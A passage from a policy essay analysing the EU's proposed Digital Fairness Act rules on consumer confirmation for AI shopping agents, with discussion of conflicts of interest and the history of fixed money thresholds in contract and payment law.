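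### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published its proposal for the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would settle part of this for consumers. The regulation would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices and its 27 national versions. The Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Under the timetable, they would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, in *Digitalregeln*, a set of expert statements for Germany's Science Media Center).

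Article 26 covers businesses that offer consumers software able to make contracts for them. Lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry set out its main rules in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). When a consumer first uses the agent, she must expressly choose one of these settings:

- She confirms every contract.
- She confirms only contracts that meet criteria she sets, such as those above a maximum price.
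- She confirms none, and the agent acts alone.

The consumer can change her choice at any time. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the provider must also confirm the choice on a durable medium, such as an e-mail. When the agent asks for approval, it must first show her key information, including the price and the trader's identity.

The rule therefore has no default, since the consumer must choose before the agent can start. This suits a lawmaker who does not know what most people want, and it keeps the provider from setting the limit alone. The third setting seems to assume that an agent can make a valid purchase without the consumer pressing the order button.

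The flight user's settings required no confirmation, an option that article 26 would have required her to choose herself. If she had instead asked to confirm anything above $400, the agent should have shown her both fares. The agent's failure to ask would not alone release her from her contract with the airline, as is also the case under article 6 of the European Law Institute's rules.

Whatever setting she picked, the agent must tell her and get her confirmation if the provider receives any payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant. An agent funded by commission would therefore have to stop each time it proposed a contract that earned its provider money, while one funded by subscriptions could buy without asking her. The recitals mention sponsored suggestions and a merchant's preference among products, so a shop's own assistant that automatically buys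 the shop's goods might also have to ask.

For commission-funded agents, this means the user must confirm every conflicted purchase, whatever the amount. It targets the providers with the most to gain from a bad choice, but it relies on people reading the prompt. About a third of Yan's participants approved travel insurance they had never requested. If users see the same disclosure on every order, they may stop reading it, and the provider will still have a record of their consent. Banning the worst conflicts, or requiring providers to repay the commission on disputed purchases, might protect users better.

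The proposal does more to protect the user's choice from pressure. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the proposal's blacklist of manipulative designs includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A provider therefore could not keep asking a user to give up her confirmations. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) adds that Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new duties. These are altering rules in Ayres's sense. In certain cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

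Article 26 excludes financial services, so it would not require an agent to ask before taking out a loan. A separate rule would stop a free trial from turning into a paid contract unless the consumer expressly agreed at the end of the trial, but Busch points out in *Digitalregeln* that a company could avoid this rule by charging one euro for the trial.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains more broadly that the proposal leaves too much work to users. The Commission considered having attention-maximising features switched off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. She fears another round of cookie banners. Her article leaves the rules on agents for later analysis, but the worry applies to them too. A new user who wants to get on with her shopping may pick "confirm none" because it means the fewest interruptions.

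### The case against compulsory rules

Sophia Tang questions whether the European Law Institute's rules are fair to traders. Her doubt applies most strongly to a mandatory rule that releases the user from an order that looked normal. Because a seller cannot contract out of such a rule, it cannot offer agents a lower price for a final sale, which some users would gladly accept. Article 26 largely avoids this problem by placing its duties on whoever supplies the agent. A rule that let the seller enforce the contract unless it could have checked the limit would also avoid it.

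Tang's other concern was the burden on suppliers. Dolejš reports that the Digital Fairness Act would apply to businesses of every size, and that authorities would consider size only when setting penalties. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, twelve months is also a short time to redesign interfaces across the whole consumer internet. But for agents, a choice of settings should be fairly cheap to build. Robinhood's card and Google's AP2 protocol already offer such a choice.

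Compulsory liability could cost much more, depending on the quality of the agent. The provider whose limit check failed once in 10,000 purchases could cover the loss by charging each user $1 more a year, and hardly anyone would miss the freedom to opt out. Compulsory liability might end the business of the careless provider above, whose agent causes $200 of overspending a year. That could be a good result if the errors come from poor testing, but it would be a loss if the agent is experimental and useful to people who understand its faults and would accept the risk.

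Dirk Staudenmayer, the Commission official, worried that some of the rules could hold back innovation. Participants at the European Law Institute's webinar discussed a possible answer, which was to use them as model contract terms instead. Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the drafters, was open to that. Model terms are easy to revise and firms can ignore them. This flexibility is useful between businesses but is a weakness in consumer contracts, where the provider chooses which terms to use.

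The Commission's own proposal, however, is stricter on confirmation in one respect than the rules Staudenmayer criticised. Article 26 of the proposal lets the consumer choose the model, while article 6 of the institute's rules seems to leave that choice to the supplier.

Busch answers the innovation objection by arguing that acting too late is now a greater risk for AI agents than acting too early. The EU adopted its main laws on online platforms when a few companies already dominated, which made intervention difficult and expensive. He cites estimates that AI agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030. He also wants rules to vary with an agent's independence, with lighter duties for agents that need approval for every purchase than for those that buy alone. Busch helped draft the institute's rules, and the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work, so he is not a neutral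 judge here.

His argument supports early rules on conflicts of interest, because business models become harder to change over time. It gives less support to writing a dollar threshold into law now, because the right figure depends on error rates that change with every new model, and a legislature loses little by waiting for better data.

In the consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies argued that no new law was needed because existing EU law already deals with the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Consumer groups asked for tighter rules, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*. Both sides mostly discussed manipulative design and influencers, and the consultation closed in October 2025, a year before the proposal appeared.

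The companies have a point that existing law often prohibits manipulative design already, and Domínguez de Olazábal accepts this. She replies that regulators have had to prove unfairness through complex assessments, and that the practices spread anyway. A specific ban is easier to enforce than a general standard, even when both cover the same conduct.

The claim is much weaker for agents, because existing law leaves both the order button and the division of losses unsettled. Busch adds that EU law protects consumers from manipulative design but doesn't give equivalent protection to agents acting for them.

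### How fixed figures age

In 1677 the English Parliament set a money threshold for contracts in the Statute of Frauds, which was meant to stop people from winning lawsuits with false testimony about spoken agreements. A sale of goods for £10 or more became unenforceable unless there was a signed note, or the buyer had accepted and received some of the goods or paid part of the price. A labourer then earned about a shilling a day, so £10 was about 200 days' pay. Parliament never raised the figure, and by the time it repealed the rule in 1954, £10 was roughly a week's wages for a manual worker.

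American states copied the idea, and a uniform act of 1906 set the amount at $500, roughly $18,000 in today's money. The Uniform Commercial Code kept that figure. In 2003 its sponsors proposed $5,000, but no state adopted the change and they withdrew it in 2011.

| Figure | First set | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| £10 for written sales contracts (England) | 1677 | None before repeal in 1954 |
| $500 for written sales contracts (US) | 1906 | None |
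| $50 limit on a cardholder's loss (US) | 1970 | None |
| $25,000 ceiling on loans under the Truth in Lending Act (US) | 1968 | $50,000 from 2011, then indexed to prices, reaching $71,900 in 2025 |
| ₹2,000 for recurring card payments without fresh authentication (India) | 2019 | ₹5,000 in 2021 and ₹15,000 in 2022 |
| €30 for online payments without strong authentication (EU) | 2018 | None |

Inflation affects each kind of limit differently. A confirmation threshold that stays at $50 for decades will eventually make the agent ask about routine purchases, and users will stop reading the questions. An authority cap that never rises will leave agents unable to make ordinary purchases. A fixed liability cap protects the user more over time, because her maximum loss shrinks in real terms. The $50 a cardholder could lose in 1970 was worth more than $400 in today's money. A legislature that wants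 to protect users could therefore leave a liability cap unadjusted more safely than a confirmation threshold.

Indexing a figure to prices prevents this slow drift without further votes. But inflation has little effect on the right threshold for an AI agent. In the formula's starting case, 3% inflation raises the threshold from $250 to about $258. If the share of wrong purchases falls from 2% to 0.5%, the threshold rises to $1,000, and a consumer price index would capture almost none of that increase.

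A regulator can take such changes into account. The Reserve Bank of India raised its limit for recurring payments more than sevenfold in three years, which a parliament would have struggled to do. But a regulator's figure can also go unchanged, as the EU's €30 limit shows. All the changes in the table were increases, which may reflect who asks for them. Merchants can show how many sales they lose to a low limit, while users who have lost money because of a high one are scattered and harder to count. A regulator setting thresholds for agents would need providers to report how often users return or dispute what their agents buy.

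The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission extend the list of banned designs without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome this and want the power to cover offline practices too. EU law requires the legislature to decide the "essential elements", so the delegation could be disputed. The power to set a money threshold would be easier to delegate if the statute stated the threshold's purpose and set a minimum and maximum.

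The remaining option is a bare standard, such as requiring confirmation for any purchase that is unusually large for this user. A standard doesn't go out of date, and it can treat a $400 grocery order differently from a $400 flight. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explained that a precise rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it suits conduct that happens often and in similar form. A standard suits rare and varied cases, where working out a rule in advance would waste effort.

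Most of what shopping agents do is frequent and repetitive, which favours a fixed figure. Software must also be able to determine before it pays whether to ask for confirmation, so a court ruling two years later would come too late. Article 26 would let consumers set the figure themselves, which removes the need for a single national amount. An official suggested figure, revised each year from providers' error data, would still help the many people who don't know what amount to enter.
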